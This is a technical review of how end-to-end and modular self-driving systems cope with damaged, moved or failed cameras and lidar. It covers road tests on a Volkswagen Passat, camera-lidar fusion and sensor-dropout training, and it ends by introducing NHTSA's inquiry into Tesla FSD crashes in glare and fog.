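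TFv6 also does much worse in an unfamiliar town. Nguyen and colleagues tested it on 12 km routes in CARLA's Town13, using a version of the driving score that adjusts for distance. It scored 14.7 with training data from that town and 4.0 without it. The original expert scored 58.5. TFv6 still beat its predecessor, which scored 2.1 without the Town13 data, but better demonstrations did not remove its dependence on familiar places.

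*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) separates the effect of unfamiliar situations from that of unfamiliar places. It uses 100 pairs of CARLA routes. The routes in each pair share a location and traffic but differ in one thing, such as an animal crossing the road instead of a pedestrian, or hay bales blocking both lanes. Across seven learned policies, the success rate fell by an average of 22.8% on the changed routes. TFv5's success rate fell from 78.5% to 61.1%.

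Some of these failures have little to do with perception. On a blocked road, TFv5 detected a vehicle in front of it and still planned to drive on at full speed. PlanT 2.0, a learned planner that receives the exact positions of all objects, lost more performance than TFv5 did. A rule-based expert lost almost none, so the routes were drivable. In the most extreme test, a wall stood across the road, usually with a picture of a road printed on it. The four best learned policies all failed, including TFv5, even though its lidar could measure the wall. An extra sensor helps little if the policy has not learned to stop for what the sensor measures, and that part of the problem seems to be one of training.

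These benchmarks contain plenty of self-induced shift and some external shift, such as new towns, new objects and simulated weather. Popov and colleagues, for example, tested their policy in weather absent from its training data. The standard benchmarks don't include dirty lenses, moved cameras or dead sensors, so studies such as *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* have to add them.

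Training helps less with bad images. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) presents a method that lets driving networks keep adjusting during use. In severe artificial fog, the method undid 58% of the increase in path error on average, but only 23% of the increase in collisions. In snow, the figures were 26% and 20%. Training in fog beforehand might do better where the images still show the road.

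### From the simulator to the road

Neither LEAD nor RAD reports a collision rate from real roads. Nguyen and colleagues improved their network's results on three sets of real recordings by training its perception part on LEAD's simulated images. On the NAVSIM v1 benchmark, for example, the score rose from 85.4 to 86.4 out of 100. That shows some transfer of perception, but the recordings can't show whether the car would recover from its own errors. The RAD-2 team drove a real car and reported that it felt safer and smoother, which is encouraging but much weaker evidence than a count of collisions. comma.ai's released software is better evidence that a policy can learn in simulation and work on the road, though with a driver supervising. Gerstenecker and colleagues explicitly do not claim that their simulator results carry over to real driving.

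Checks outside the trained policy can also help in a more realistic simulator. *Guarded Latent TransFuser with a Risk-Aware Decision Layer* (2026) tests a camera-only relative of TFv5 in five-second reconstructions of real drives. The imitation-trained policy sometimes kept going where the human driver had stopped behind another vehicle. An added layer tracks the vehicle ahead, estimates the free space near the car and adjusts the planned path. In 3,625 test scenes, the layer more than halved the number with an incident. It also relies on cameras, so glare that blinds the policy could blind the layer too.

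## Perturbed and moved sensors: tests on a real car and in simulation

Cameras on real cars get dirty, face the sun and shift in their mounts. Most research on such sensor perturbations relies on recordings or simulators. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) instead altered the live camera and lidar data of a Volkswagen Passat while it drove along a public street.

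### A Passat on a 450-metre street

The street is 450 m long and has three curves, no lane markings and no intersections. Parked cars stuck out into the right-hand lane, so the Passat had to steer around them. It drove at a constant 20 km/h.

In the camera tests, a small neural network set the steering angle from each camera image. Its design follows DAVE-2, the network from NVIDIA's 2016 experiments. The researchers trained it on 292,000 pairs of images and steering commands from 150 drives along the same street. They added mirror images with the steering reversed, but they don't describe adding shifted views like those Pomerleau and NVIDIA used to teach recovery.

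Most of the 41 camera perturbations and 31 lidar perturbations came from existing software libraries. The camera perturbations include noise, blur, frost, glare, false colours and patterns drawn over the image, each at five levels of severity. The lidar perturbations remove points, move them or add false ones, at three levels.

The study tested these perturbations in three ways. The offline test applied each one to a 128-second recording and measured how much the system's output changed. The hardware-in-the-loop test replayed recorded data on the car's computers to check that the perturbation software could keep up with the sensors. The vehicle-in-the-loop test altered live data while the car drove, so it was the only closed-loop test.

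Five camera perturbations took longer than the 33 milliseconds available per image, and the researchers left them out of the road tests. Rain and fog were among them. The slowest lidar snow model needed more than half a minute per scan. For lidar, the researchers therefore wrote quick approximations of bad weather, in which a laser return from distance $d$ survives with probability

$$P(d) = e^{-\alpha d}$$

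where $\alpha$ sets the severity. If $\alpha$ is 0.02 per metre, 82% of the returns from 10 m away survive, but only 37% of those from 50 m.

### Which perturbations made the car fail

The researchers first tested each of the remaining 36 camera perturbations at level 5, the most severe, and tried the next level down if the car failed. At level 5, the car finished the route with 21 of the perturbations and failed with the other 15.

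The table compares 11 of the 36 with their offline results. The offline error is the typical (root-mean-square) change in the network's output at whichever level changed it most, converted here to degrees of steering-wheel angle.

| Perturbation | Offline error | Levels that caused failure | What happened on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowflakes | 138° | 2 to 5 | Steering too erratic to start the run |
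| False colours | 101° | 3 to 5 | Collision |
| Frost | 93° | 2 to 5 | Turned too sharply at level 2, collision at 3 to 5 |
| Sun glare | 86° | 3 to 5 | Turned too little and drifted wide |
| Raindrops | 79° | None | Finished |
| Contrast equalisation | 65° | None | Finished, with very jerky steering |
| Outlines of edges | 52° | None | Finished |
| JPEG compression | 49° | 3 to 5 | Turned too sharply |
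| Glass blur | 41° | 3 to 5 | Turned too sharply |
| Pixelation | 36° | 5 | Turned too sharply |
| High-pass filter | 18° | 5 | Collision |

Sun glare made the car run wide about halfway through the route. Before colliding, the car covered between 13% and 57% of the route with false colours, and 96% with the high-pass filter, which keeps fine detail but removes gradual changes in brightness.

The study includes only 119 road runs across both sensors, or about one for each perturbation and level, so a single failure at level 5 could be partly bad luck. Failures at three or four levels in a row, as with frost or JPEG compression, are much more convincing.

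### What the offline error missed

Raindrops changed the network's steering more than four times as much as the high-pass filter did, but only the filter led to a collision. Across all the camera tests, the rank correlation between offline error and failure rate was 0.56, where 1 would mean that both ranked the perturbations in the same order and 0 that the rankings were unrelated. The largest single steering change in the recording had a similar correlation with failure rate, 0.55.

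Lambertenghi and colleagues also compared the five worst combinations of perturbation and level in each test, and found no overlap between the offline and road lists. This is weaker evidence than it seems because, with about one run per combination, dozens of combinations have a failure rate of 100%, and choosing the worst five among them is close to arbitrary.

An offline test can still be useful for screening for harmful perturbations. The four perturbations with the highest average offline error all made the car fail at level 3 or below. The test is much less reliable for showing that a perturbation is harmless.

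Larger planners show a similar gap even with clean cameras. In a Bench2Drive comparison in *Bridging Past and Future* (2025), the planner UniAD had an average path error of 0.73 m and a driving score of 45.8. TCP-traj had more than twice the path error, 1.70 m, but a higher driving score, 59.9.

Part of the problem is that past motion predicts a recorded path very well. *GWMDriveVLA* (2026) cites work on nuScenes, a widely used collection of real drives, in which a small network that received only the car's own motion matched planners that used cameras. Some of the camera-based planners barely got worse when researchers blanked out their images. Such a planner would look very robust to dirt on the lens because its score hardly depended on the cameras. But the planner in *Bridging Past and Future* did depend on its cameras, and its average path error rose from 0.59 to 2.76 m when the images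 were blank.

### How a small steering bias becomes a crash

Suppose a perturbation makes the network hold the steering wheel 5° too far to the right. In a car with a typical steering ratio of 15 to 1, the front wheels point a third of a degree off course. If the axles are 2.8 m apart, the car follows an arc with a curvature $\kappa$ of about 0.0021 per metre, and after $x$ metres it is off course by roughly

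$$y = \tfrac{1}{2}\kappa x^2$$

At 20 km/h, that is about 30 cm after three seconds and 1.2 m after six. An offline test would record only the 5° error.

On the road, the network also receives images that show the car off centre, and it may correct for this. If it removes a tenth of the offset at each step, as in the comma.ai example, a constant push of 3 cm per step settles at an offset of about 30 cm. A 4 cm push would settle at 40 cm, but if the training data contain no views from more than 35 cm off centre, the network may no longer correct properly before the car gets there. A slightly stronger perturbation can therefore make the car leave the road instead of settling at a steady offset.

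The results for glass blur fit this explanation. At level 2 the car finished, but its average deviation was the largest of any camera perturbation in the successful runs. At level 3 it turned too sharply and failed. The surroundings also matter. Failures clustered at a few places, including a turn midway through the route with parked cars just after it, where an offset that would be harmless on an empty straight can cause a collision.

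Some failures had no such build-up. Snowflakes made the steering unstable as soon as the system started. With the high-pass filter, the car's average deviation before the collision at level 5 was 0.80, slightly less than its average of 0.83 in the successful run at level 4.

### Training on damaged images

The researchers then trained the network further on its original images plus one copy of each, altered by a random perturbation at a random level. They tested the result on the full 450 m route under real disturbances: a wet road, mud on the windscreen, raindrops and low sun. Each network drove three times in each of these conditions and three times in normal conditions.

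The retrained network finished all 15 runs. The original network finished its three normal runs and one of the three on the wet road, but none of the nine with mud, raindrops or sun. All three of its runs in the sun ended in collisions, two of them within the first 14% of the route.

This is strong evidence that much of the weakness came from training. The camera was the same and the network had no other sensor, so the images must still have contained enough information to steer by, at least on a familiar street.

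The comparison is limited because training and testing took place on the same street, although in different seasons. It also lacked a third network given the same amount of extra training on clean images, so some of the gain may have come from longer training. The retrained network did drive slightly closer to the normal path even in good conditions.

Tests with artificial raindrops poorly predicted how the original network would handle real ones. It finished the shorter test route with artificial raindrops at the highest severity, but failed in all three runs with real raindrops on the full route. Training on a wide mixture of perturbations still helped, and Lambertenghi and colleagues conclude that artificial effects can be useful for training without being physically accurate.

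### A modular lidar system on the same street

The researchers also tested Autoware Mini, a modular system that used lidar. It removes the ground from each scan, groups the remaining points into objects and draws a box around each. The planner then finds a path around the boxes, using a detailed map and satellite positioning accurate to about 2 cm.

Twenty lidar perturbations ran fast enough to use in road tests. Sixteen of them made the car fail at the highest severity, and six made it fail at all three severity levels. Most failures were collisions.

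These figures do not show that lidar is more fragile than a camera, or that modular software is more fragile than a neural network. The perturbations and their severity scales differed, and the lidar car drove a longer part of the street. It also had a map, which the steering network did not have.

The lidar results show that the gap between offline tests and driving is not limited to end-to-end policies. Impulse noise, which displaces scattered points, left 96% of the system's detections intact on average, but the car failed at every severity level. Randomly thinning the points removed 26% of detections, yet the car finished even at the highest severity. The rank correlation between lost detections and failure was 0.40, lower than for the camera network.

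The researchers noticed that vehicles sometimes vanished briefly from the detections. A box missing for two scans is gone for 0.4 seconds, during which the self-driving car travels about 2 m. Such a gap barely changes the average detection rate, but the planner may already have chosen a path through the undetected parked car.

Shifting the lidar data relative to the car also caused failure at every level. The camera tests had no equivalent, because none of the 41 perturbations moved the camera.

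### A camera one degree out of place

A single camera can estimate the distance to a point on a flat road from the point's angle below the horizon. If the camera is at height $h$ and the angle is $\theta$, the distance is

$$d = \frac{h}{\tan\theta}$$

A camera 1.5 m above the road sees a point 30 m away at 2.9° below the horizon. If a knock tilts the camera by one degree and nobody notices, the software measures the angle as either 3.9° or 1.9°, depending on the direction of the tilt, and places the point about 22 m or 46 m away. In the second case, a car that needs to stop within 30 m appears to have about 50% more room than it does.

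The effect is far larger than the 1.75 m sideways shift at 100 m that Iqbal and colleagues calculated for the same one-degree error. Distant points on the road lie so close to the horizon that a small change in angle means a large change in distance.

Camera height matters as well. If the camera were 0.8 m above the road but the software still assumed 1.5 m, the point at 30 m would appear to be 56 m away. An end-to-end network doesn't apply this formula explicitly, but if all its training images came from one camera position, it may have learned much the same relationship between a point's distance and its vertical position in the image.

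### Planners with moved cameras

Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *VR-Drive*, built a benchmark to measure this. They turned 146 recorded nuScenes scenes into 3D models and produced new images from them as if the cameras had tilted or moved. Each scene took more than eight hours of computing. In April 2026, Hashimoto, Goto and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Viewpoint-Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving with 3D Foundation Model Priors*, used the same benchmark to test a planner called World4Drive and a modified version of it. The table gives the average error of the planned path in metres:

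| Planner | Original position | Pitch +5° | Pitch −10° | 1 m higher | 0.7 m lower | 1 m along the car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD-MLP (no cameras) | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| VAD | 0.72 | 0.68 | 1.02 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 1.46 | 1.21 | 1.57 |
| World4Drive | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 1.06 | 5.01 | 7.10 |
| World4Drive, modified | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 6.61 |
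| VR-Drive | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

Among the camera-based planners, accuracy at the original camera position did not predict robustness to moving the cameras. World4Drive had the lowest error at the original position but by far the highest when the cameras were mounted lower or farther along the car.

The first row shows why path error is a limited measure. AD-MLP uses no camera images, so moving the cameras changes nothing, and it has the lowest error in every column. Path error can also stay low when collisions increase. With a pitch of −10°, the error for BEV-Planner, which relies partly on the car's own motion, was 0.54 m, compared with 0.55 m originally, but the share of its planned paths that led to a collision rose from 0.22% to 0.76%.

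Cho and colleagues therefore ran closed-loop tests in CARLA too. AD-MLP's driving score there was only 13.6. The table shows the scores of three camera-based policies. The baseline is VR-Drive's network without its special training:

| Policy | Original position | Pitch +5° | Pitch −10° | 1 m higher | 0.7 m lower | 1 m along the car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 92.7 | 70.3 | 4.7 | 88.5 | 0 | 91.1 |
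| Baseline | 76.5 | 69.4 | 45.7 | 48.7 | 41.6 | 36.0 |
| VR-Drive | 84.0 | 75.0 | 91.3 | 98.4 | 80.7 | 95.9 |

TCP's score hardly changed when its camera was a metre higher, but fell to zero when the camera was 0.7 m lower, because the car did not drive and so completed none of the route. With a pitch of −10°, the baseline still completed 99% of its routes but lost more than half of its score to infractions.

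The test covered only a fifth of a set of short routes. VR-Drive scored higher with most of the moved cameras than with the original ones. This is probably noise, which means that small differences in this table mean little. The drops from 92.7 to 4.7 and to zero are too large to dismiss as noise.

### Training for a moved camera

VR-Drive trains on shifted views, much like Pomerleau's network. It builds a rough 3D model of each scene out of Gaussian blobs, as RAD does, but quickly enough to use during training. It then draws the scene from a random camera position and learns to plan from the new view. On the nuScenes benchmark, this and related changes reduced the average path error with moved cameras from 0.91 to 0.68 m, and the collision rate from 0.30% to 0.11%.

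As with ALVINN, the engineer has to guess how large the shifts will be. When Cho and colleagues restricted the training views to smaller shifts than those in the test, the average path error rose to 0.82 m, erasing more than half of the improvement. The collision rate stayed low, at 0.13%. The method also needs accurate measurements of the camera's position, so it suits a manufacturer fitting the same system to a different vehicle better than a driver whose camera has slipped.

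Hashimoto and colleagues tried to avoid extra views. They gave World4Drive features from a large network that had learned 3D geometry from many other images. This helped greatly when the cameras were lower, but hardly at all when they were moved a metre along the car.

Their explanation involves the way the planner uses camera position. It estimates the depth $D$ of each pixel $(u,v)$ and converts it to a 3D position relative to the car:

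$$\mathbf{p} = \mathbf{R}\left(\mathbf{K}^{-1}[u,v,1]^\top D(u,v)\right) + \mathbf{d}$$

$\mathbf{K}$ describes the camera's optics, $\mathbf{R}$ its direction and $\mathbf{d}$ its position on the car. Each camera's $\mathbf{d}$ stayed the same throughout training, so moving all the cameras by a metre gave the planner a set of positions it had never received, even though the positions were correct.

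To test this, the researchers kept the images from the moved cameras but calculated the positions with the old camera settings. The path error fell from 6.61 to 0.51 m, almost the same as with unmoved cameras. Nearly all the added error had therefore come from calculated positions that were accurate but unfamiliar to the policy, and little from the new view itself.

The old settings place every object a metre from its true position relative to the car, so using them is not a real repair. But the experiment shows that giving a network the correct camera position doesn't help if the network has never had to use that information.

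### Do larger planners cope better with dirt?

The network in the Passat was small and learned one street, so a larger planner with more varied training might tolerate a dirty camera better. *PriorEye* (Yeon, Ramtoula and De Martini, 2026) tested GTRS-Dense, a planner with about 84 million parameters, by laying pictures of real fingerprints, frost and mud over its camera images and measuring its score on the difficult scenes of the NAVSIM v2 benchmark. The score runs from 0 to 100 and combines several measures, including collisions, staying on the road and progress.

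| Camera condition | GTRS-Dense | With stored street images |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 44.9 | 48.6 |
| Light mud | 42.3 | 47.9 |
| Handprints | 40.3 | 45.4 |
| Fingerprints | 40.0 | 45.1 |
| Frost | 34.6 | 38.1 |
| Heavy mud | 21.0 | 32.8 |

The larger planner lost 6% of its score under light mud but 53% under heavy mud, so it clearly shares the weakness. We can't tell from the table whether it would fail as abruptly as the Passat did, because the benchmark scores planned paths in recorded and synthetic scenes instead of letting a car drive on and accumulate errors.

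The right-hand column shows a partial remedy that doesn't depend on the car's cameras. Yeon and colleagues stored information from Google Street View images at five-metre intervals and gave the planner the images for the next 100 m of its route. These images can show a stop sign that mud has hidden. When the researchers deliberately supplied images from 500 m away, the planner's score fell from 48.6 to 45.3, still slightly higher than without stored images.

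However, street images taken months earlier can't show a pedestrian or a stopped lorry. Even with these images, heavy mud cut the planner's score by a third, and frost cut it by nearly as large a proportion as before.

The adaptation method in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* also raised the driving scores of five planners on ten Bench2Drive routes with severe camera noise. The comparison favours the method because it uses the best of the available settings for each planner. In a separate open-loop analysis, the adaptation worsened results in some scenes.

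Changes in visual style, as well as dirt, can cause problems for larger planners. *The Constant Eye* (2026) uses an image generator to change the style of a scene while keeping every object in place, and finds that several current planners are fragile under this change. *Hidden Hazards* (2026) controls where the damage falls in the image relative to the hazard. That seems more useful than covering images at random, where mud over the sky could count as equally severe as mud over a pedestrian.

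### Faults that these tests leave out

Perturbation tests mostly imitate weather, dirt and poor image quality. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sorts sensor faults by origin into five groups: hardware, environment, calibration, software and combinations of these. The paper's software can imitate 94 faults: 41 in cameras, 27 in lidar and 26 in radar.

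Many software faults leave the image looking undamaged. If a camera's driver program crashes, the system may keep receiving the last good frame. At 20 km/h, the Passat would travel 5.6 m every second while the image stayed the same. Frames can also arrive late. The camera delays in Possenti and colleagues' software range from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds, so at the Passat's speed the image would show the road from a position 0.6 to 4.4 m back. None of the Passat's camera perturbations tests frozen or late frames. Bench2Drive-Robust, a newer closed-loop benchmark that *Hidden Hazards* describes, includes interrupted camera streams and delayed control.

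Vibration and heat can slowly move a sensor out of calibration. Each sensor still produces normal data, but the camera and lidar gradually place the same objects in different positions. Giving more weight to the more reliable sensor doesn't help, because neither appears faulty. The car needs a separate check that the sensors' measurements match.

Faults can also combine. A small crack in a lens may let in moisture, which condenses and scatters light in a way that neither fault would alone. The Passat study applied one artificial perturbation at a time. Possenti and colleagues did consider combinations, but derived them by reasoning from single faults, not from records of real failures.

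The severity levels also don't correspond to measured conditions. Possenti and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't calibrated theirs against real degraded sensors. The Passat failed with frost at level 2, but the study does not relate that level to a measured amount of ice on a windscreen or estimate how often a driver would encounter it.

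## Camera and lidar in one network when one sensor fails

The Passat's steering network had only a camera, so it had no other view of the road when mud or low sun spoiled the image. Adding lidar often improves driving while both sensors work, but whether the car can still drive when one fails depends on how the network has learned to combine them.

### TransFuser

*TransFuser* (Chitta, Prakash and colleagues, 2022) trained a single network to drive from camera and lidar data. One branch processes a wide image from three front cameras. The other processes an overhead grid of lidar points that extends 32 m ahead of the car. At four stages, attention layers update each patch of the image or grid with a weighted combination of patches from both. The network then adds the outputs of the two branches and predicts four points for the car to follow. It learned from 228,000 frames of expert driving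 in the CARLA simulator.

The researchers also created the original Longest6 benchmark, with routes averaging 1.5 km, dense traffic, and a different combination of weather and daylight on each route. TransFuser's driving score was 47.3, compared with 37.3 for a camera-only version. A simpler design, which processed the two sensors separately and added the results at the end, scored 22.5, so adding a second sensor can make a policy worse if the two are combined badly, even when both sensors work.

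TransFuser mixes camera and lidar features, which helps the car relate a distant traffic light to nearby vehicles but also means that bad data from one sensor can affect how the network processes the other's. In the last stage, about 90% or more of the lidar patches examined had a camera patch among their five largest attention weights. The lidar branch therefore can't serve as an independent check when the camera image is bad.

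### Why losing a sensor can be worse than never having it

Suppose a network estimates the car's distance from the lane centre by averaging a lidar estimate $x_L$ and a camera estimate $x_C$:

$$\hat{x} = w_L x_L + w_C x_C, \qquad w_L + w_C = 1$$

If the typical error is 10 cm for lidar and 30 cm for the camera, and the errors are independent, the best weights are 0.9 for lidar and 0.1 for the camera. The combined error is then about 9.5 cm, slightly lower than with lidar alone.

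Now the lidar fails and its estimate becomes zero. The car is 30 cm off centre and the camera measures this correctly, but the network computes 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 30 = 3 cm. A camera-only policy would have used 30 cm. In the comma.ai example, a car that drifted 1 cm per step and corrected a tenth of its offset settled 10 cm off centre. With this network and a failed lidar, the same car would correct only a hundredth of its offset and settle 1 metre off centre.

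Training on working sensors does not prevent this, because 0.9 and 0.1 are the best weights for those data. It may also leave the camera branch undertrained, because once the lidar branch accounts for most of the correct answer, little error remains for the camera branch to learn from.

A network can also learn to brake only when the camera and lidar both detect an obstacle, which avoids many false stops if each sensor sometimes detects obstacles that aren't there. But if the lidar fails, the network won't brake for any obstacle, including those the camera detects. Even working sensors often disagree. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, found that 16.8% of traffic cones were detected only by the camera, nearly six times the share for trucks. They describe the weights that fusion networks learn as "neither characterized nor auditable",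 so an engineer may not discover that a network needs both sensors to agree until one fails.

Object detectors make the effect easy to measure, because researchers can switch off a sensor and count what the detector still finds. The table shows detection accuracy out of 100 (mean average precision) on nuScenes, as reported by Cha, Joo and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Multimodal 3D Object Detection via Modality-Agnostic Decoding and Proximity-based Modality Ensemble*:

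| Detector | Both sensors | Lidar only | Camera only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMT, trained on lidar alone | – | 62.4 | – |
| CMT, trained on cameras alone | – | – | 40.6 |
| CMT, trained on both | 70.3 | 61.7 | 38.3 |
| BEVFusion, trained on both | 68.5 | 60.4 | 0.2 |
| MEFormer, trained on both | 71.5 | 63.6 | 42.5 |

With only one sensor available, the jointly trained CMT did slightly worse than a version trained on that sensor alone. The gap is small because CMT's training included examples with a sensor missing. *Cross Modal Transformer* (2023) reports that without those examples, CMT detected nothing useful when the lidar was missing. BEVFusion failed in the same way.

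MEFormer, Cha's own detector, beat both single-sensor versions of CMT. During training, it detects objects three times, using both sensors, lidar alone and cameras alone, with a separate loss for each. Joint training can therefore strengthen each sensor's branch, but only if it also trains each branch to detect objects alone.

### Practising with a missing sensor

The usual way to train a network to handle a failed sensor is sensor dropout. In some training examples, the software removes one sensor's data but leaves the correct answer unchanged, so the network has to learn to produce that answer from the remaining data.

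*UniBEV* (Wang, Caesar and colleagues, 2023) varied this practice for a detector that, much like the one above, combines the sensors by a learned weighted average. If one sensor is missing, the other automatically gets a weight of 1, but this reweighting was not enough by itself. Camera-only accuracy was 3.0 when the dropout examples never included cameras alone and 35.0 when half of them did, close to the 36.9 of a model trained only on cameras. With the same practice, filling the missing sensor's place with zeros instead of reweighting gave 34.4, so the practice mattered far more than the formula for combining the sensors.

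Dropout can't replace the information a missing sensor would have supplied. Wang's detector still lost 45% of its accuracy without lidar. *MambaFusion* (2026), a newer detector trained with dropout, lost 33% without lidar and 15% without cameras.

*MAMMOTH* (Kotian, Subramanyan and Sundaram, 2026) tested dropout in an end-to-end policy on a real off-road robot moving at about 0.8 metres per second. The robot had a colour camera, a thermal camera, lidar and a speed reading. With everything working, it had 0.7 collisions per minute by day and 0.8 at night. Without lidar, it had 1.2 by day and 0.9 at night. Each test with a missing sensor lasted only 12 minutes, so the difference at night amounts to about one collision.

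With only the colour camera, the robot had 1.5 collisions per minute by day, between the rates for two versions of NoMaD, a camera-only policy (1.3 and 2.1). That is a good result for a policy that has lost its other sensors. However, the researchers did not test a version trained without dropout, so we can't tell how much dropout helped.

### When a sensor is wrong instead of missing

A sensor failure is fairly easy to detect when the data stop, but harder when the sensor keeps sending plausible but wrong data. For example, a lidar knocked one degree out of line could place a car exactly in the middle of its lane when the car is 30 cm off centre. The weighted average is again 3 cm, but this time no data are missing.

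Hao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters for Robust Multi-Sensor HD Map Construction?*, tested dropout against 13 combinations of camera and lidar corruption, each at three levels of severity. Their networks, MapTR and HIMap, draw lane dividers, pedestrian crossings and road edges from sensor data. The table shows the percentage of its clean accuracy that each version kept:

| Corruption | MapTR | MapTR with dropout | HIMap | HIMap with dropout |
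|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera failure | 79% | 82% | 63% | 87% |
| Lost camera frames | 75% | 81% | 59% | 85% |
| Fog | 68% | 63% | 76% | 71% |
| Snow | 20% | 21% | 24% | 27% |
| Camera and lidar misaligned | 69% | 57% | 77% | 72% |
| Average of all 13 | 70% | 70% | 68% | 77% |

Dropout helped when camera data disappeared, which is the kind of fault it imitates. It made both networks worse in fog and when the sensors were misaligned. This may be because dropout teaches a network to rely on each sensor on its own, which is unhelpful when a sensor still produces data but the data are wrong. In snow, which degraded the data from both sensors, neither network kept much accuracy with or without dropout.

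Augmenting the image and lidar data and adding a new fusion module raised the averages to 79% and 82%, but both networks handled misalignment worse than before.

### Estimating reliability by location

Dropout also treats a sensor as either present or absent, while mud on a lens may cover one corner of the image and leave the rest usable. In August 2026, Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion*, proposed a network that estimates each sensor's reliability at every location. Its training works as follows:

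1. Software damages clean data with one of eight camera faults, such as mud, flare or darkness, or one of five lidar faults, such as dust or a blocked wedge of the scan. It records the damage at each location in a mask $M$, from 0 (untouched) to 1 (destroyed).
2. Two separate networks learn to interpret the scene, one from the camera and one from the lidar. At each location they also output a variance $V$, a measure of how uncertain their interpretation is.
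3. The researchers freeze both networks and train a further part that combines their features and plans a path.

In step 2, training pushes the variance for damaged data towards

$$V_{\text{target}} = V_{\text{clean}}\, e^{\alpha M}$$

For most outputs $\alpha$ is 3, so the variance should be about 20 times as high where the data are destroyed. The combining part then multiplies the features of sensor $m$ at location $x$ by

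$$A_m(x) = t_m\, e^{-\eta_m V_m(x)}$$

The exponential is a local gate that suppresses damaged areas. If the learned constant $\eta_m$ were 0.1, features with a variance of 1 would keep 90% of their strength, and features with a variance of 20 would keep 14%. The factor $t_m$ is the overall trust in the sensor. The two trust values add to 1, and neither can fall below 0.15. In the lane example, trust in the dead lidar could fall to 0.15, and the estimated offset would then be 0.85 × 30 = 25.5 cm instead of 3 cm.

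### Driving with damaged sensors

Tao and colleagues tested the network on the Longest6 routes. For each route they picked a camera fault and a lidar fault at random, then applied one or both to every frame. The scores are averages over three runs:

| Policy | Camera damaged | Lidar damaged | Both damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights for both sensors | 14.7 | 16.2 | 10.8 |
| TransFuser | 32.1 | 36.4 | 24.5 |
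| Variance-guided fusion | 42.6 | 44.9 | 38.2 |

TransFuser is the closest available comparison for the driving scores. It used the same kinds of image and lidar networks, the same recorded driving and the same path predictor, but combined the sensors with ordinary attention. Tao and colleagues do not specify whether it was also trained on the simulated faults. If it was not, some of the difference in scores may come from training on damaged data rather than from the gate.

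The scores also vary between runs, with standard deviations of 5 to 7 points, so the 8.5-point gap with damaged lidar is not conclusive by itself. Chitta and colleagues had found that a single trained TransFuser could score from 44 to 59 on the same routes. The 13.7-point gap with both sensors damaged is harder to attribute to chance.

In an open-loop test with about half the data from both sensors damaged, switching off the gate and trust weights raised the typical path error from about 0.3 m to 1.3 m. This may overstate their benefit, because the rest of the network had trained on features that the gate had already weighted.

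The reweighting worked much better for lidar faults than for camera faults. As lidar damage rose to 90%, the average weight on lidar features fell from 0.25 to 0.01. The same amount of camera damage lowered the camera's weight only from 0.50 to 0.38. When both sensors were damaged, the camera's weight went up. Because the weights must add up to 1, they can show which sensor is more reliable, but not that both are unreliable.

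For that case the network also outputs an uncertainty for the whole planned path. A separate controller could use it to slow or stop the car, but the driving tests did not include one. Tao and colleagues recommend an independent check of sensor health or a fallback for a complete loss of signal, because the gate can then no longer find reliable data.

### The cost on clean inputs

Training a network with missing sensors does not have to make it less accurate when both sensors work. In Hao's tests, dropout alone raised clean accuracy by 1.6 points for MapTR and 0.4 for HIMap. Cha's three-way training raised it by 1.0 point. But the balance of dropout examples affects the result. In Wang's study, accuracy with both sensors was 60.8 when those examples never included cameras alone and 64.2 with an even split.

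These figures measure perception rather than driving. Tao and colleagues report no driving score with undamaged sensors, so it is unknown whether variance-guided fusion helps or hurts normal driving.

### What the two sensors still share

With suitable training, a fused policy can keep driving through some sensor faults. This gives it partial redundancy in sensing, but not in the other functions driving requires. For example, lidar can't detect the colour of a traffic light, so the lidar-only policy in Tao's tests often ran red lights.

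Both sensors also feed one set of planning weights. TFv5, a later version of TransFuser, failed Fail2Drive's wall test despite having lidar. The camera and lidar branches learned from the same drives, so neither learned from situations missing from those recordings. If the one computer that runs the network crashes, the system can't use either sensor's data, even if both are clean.

The methods also depend on the engineer's list of faults. Tao's 13 faults don't include frozen frames, delayed data or moved sensors. Each variance estimate uses only one sensor's data, so a sharp image from a crooked camera would probably count as reliable. Even though training included a mild colour shift, it raised the camera's variance by only about 10%. Tao and colleagues did not test whether this shift affects driving.

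TransFuser's software includes a small, more independent safeguard, a lidar check that uses no learned weights. To overcome the inertia problem, a controller makes the car creep forward after 55 seconds at a standstill, unless the lidar detects something in a small box ahead. When Chitta and colleagues applied this check throughout the drive, a camera-only network's Longest6 score rose from 42 to 50, about the same as a fused network's score with the same check (49).

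They had tuned the size of the box on those routes. On CARLA's secret test routes, the check raised the camera-only network's score from 42 to 47 but lowered the fused network's from 51 to 42, because the car completed much less of each route. A simple rule can stop the car when the network misses an obstacle, but finding a way around the obstacle takes a second system that can interpret the whole scene. This is why Mobileye builds two separate perception systems.

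## Tesla's camera-only system in glare, fog and dust

Tesla began dropping radar from its cars in mid-2021, and its driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), now relies on cameras alone. FSD steers and brakes, but the driver must supervise it at all times and take over when it fails. Since 2024, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has been investigating whether FSD can detect when glare, fog or dust has blinded its cameras, and whether it warns the driver in time.

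### Nine crashes

NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's FSD on October 17, 2024, because of four crashes. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2024) describes cars that drove into sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD switched on. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another injured someone.

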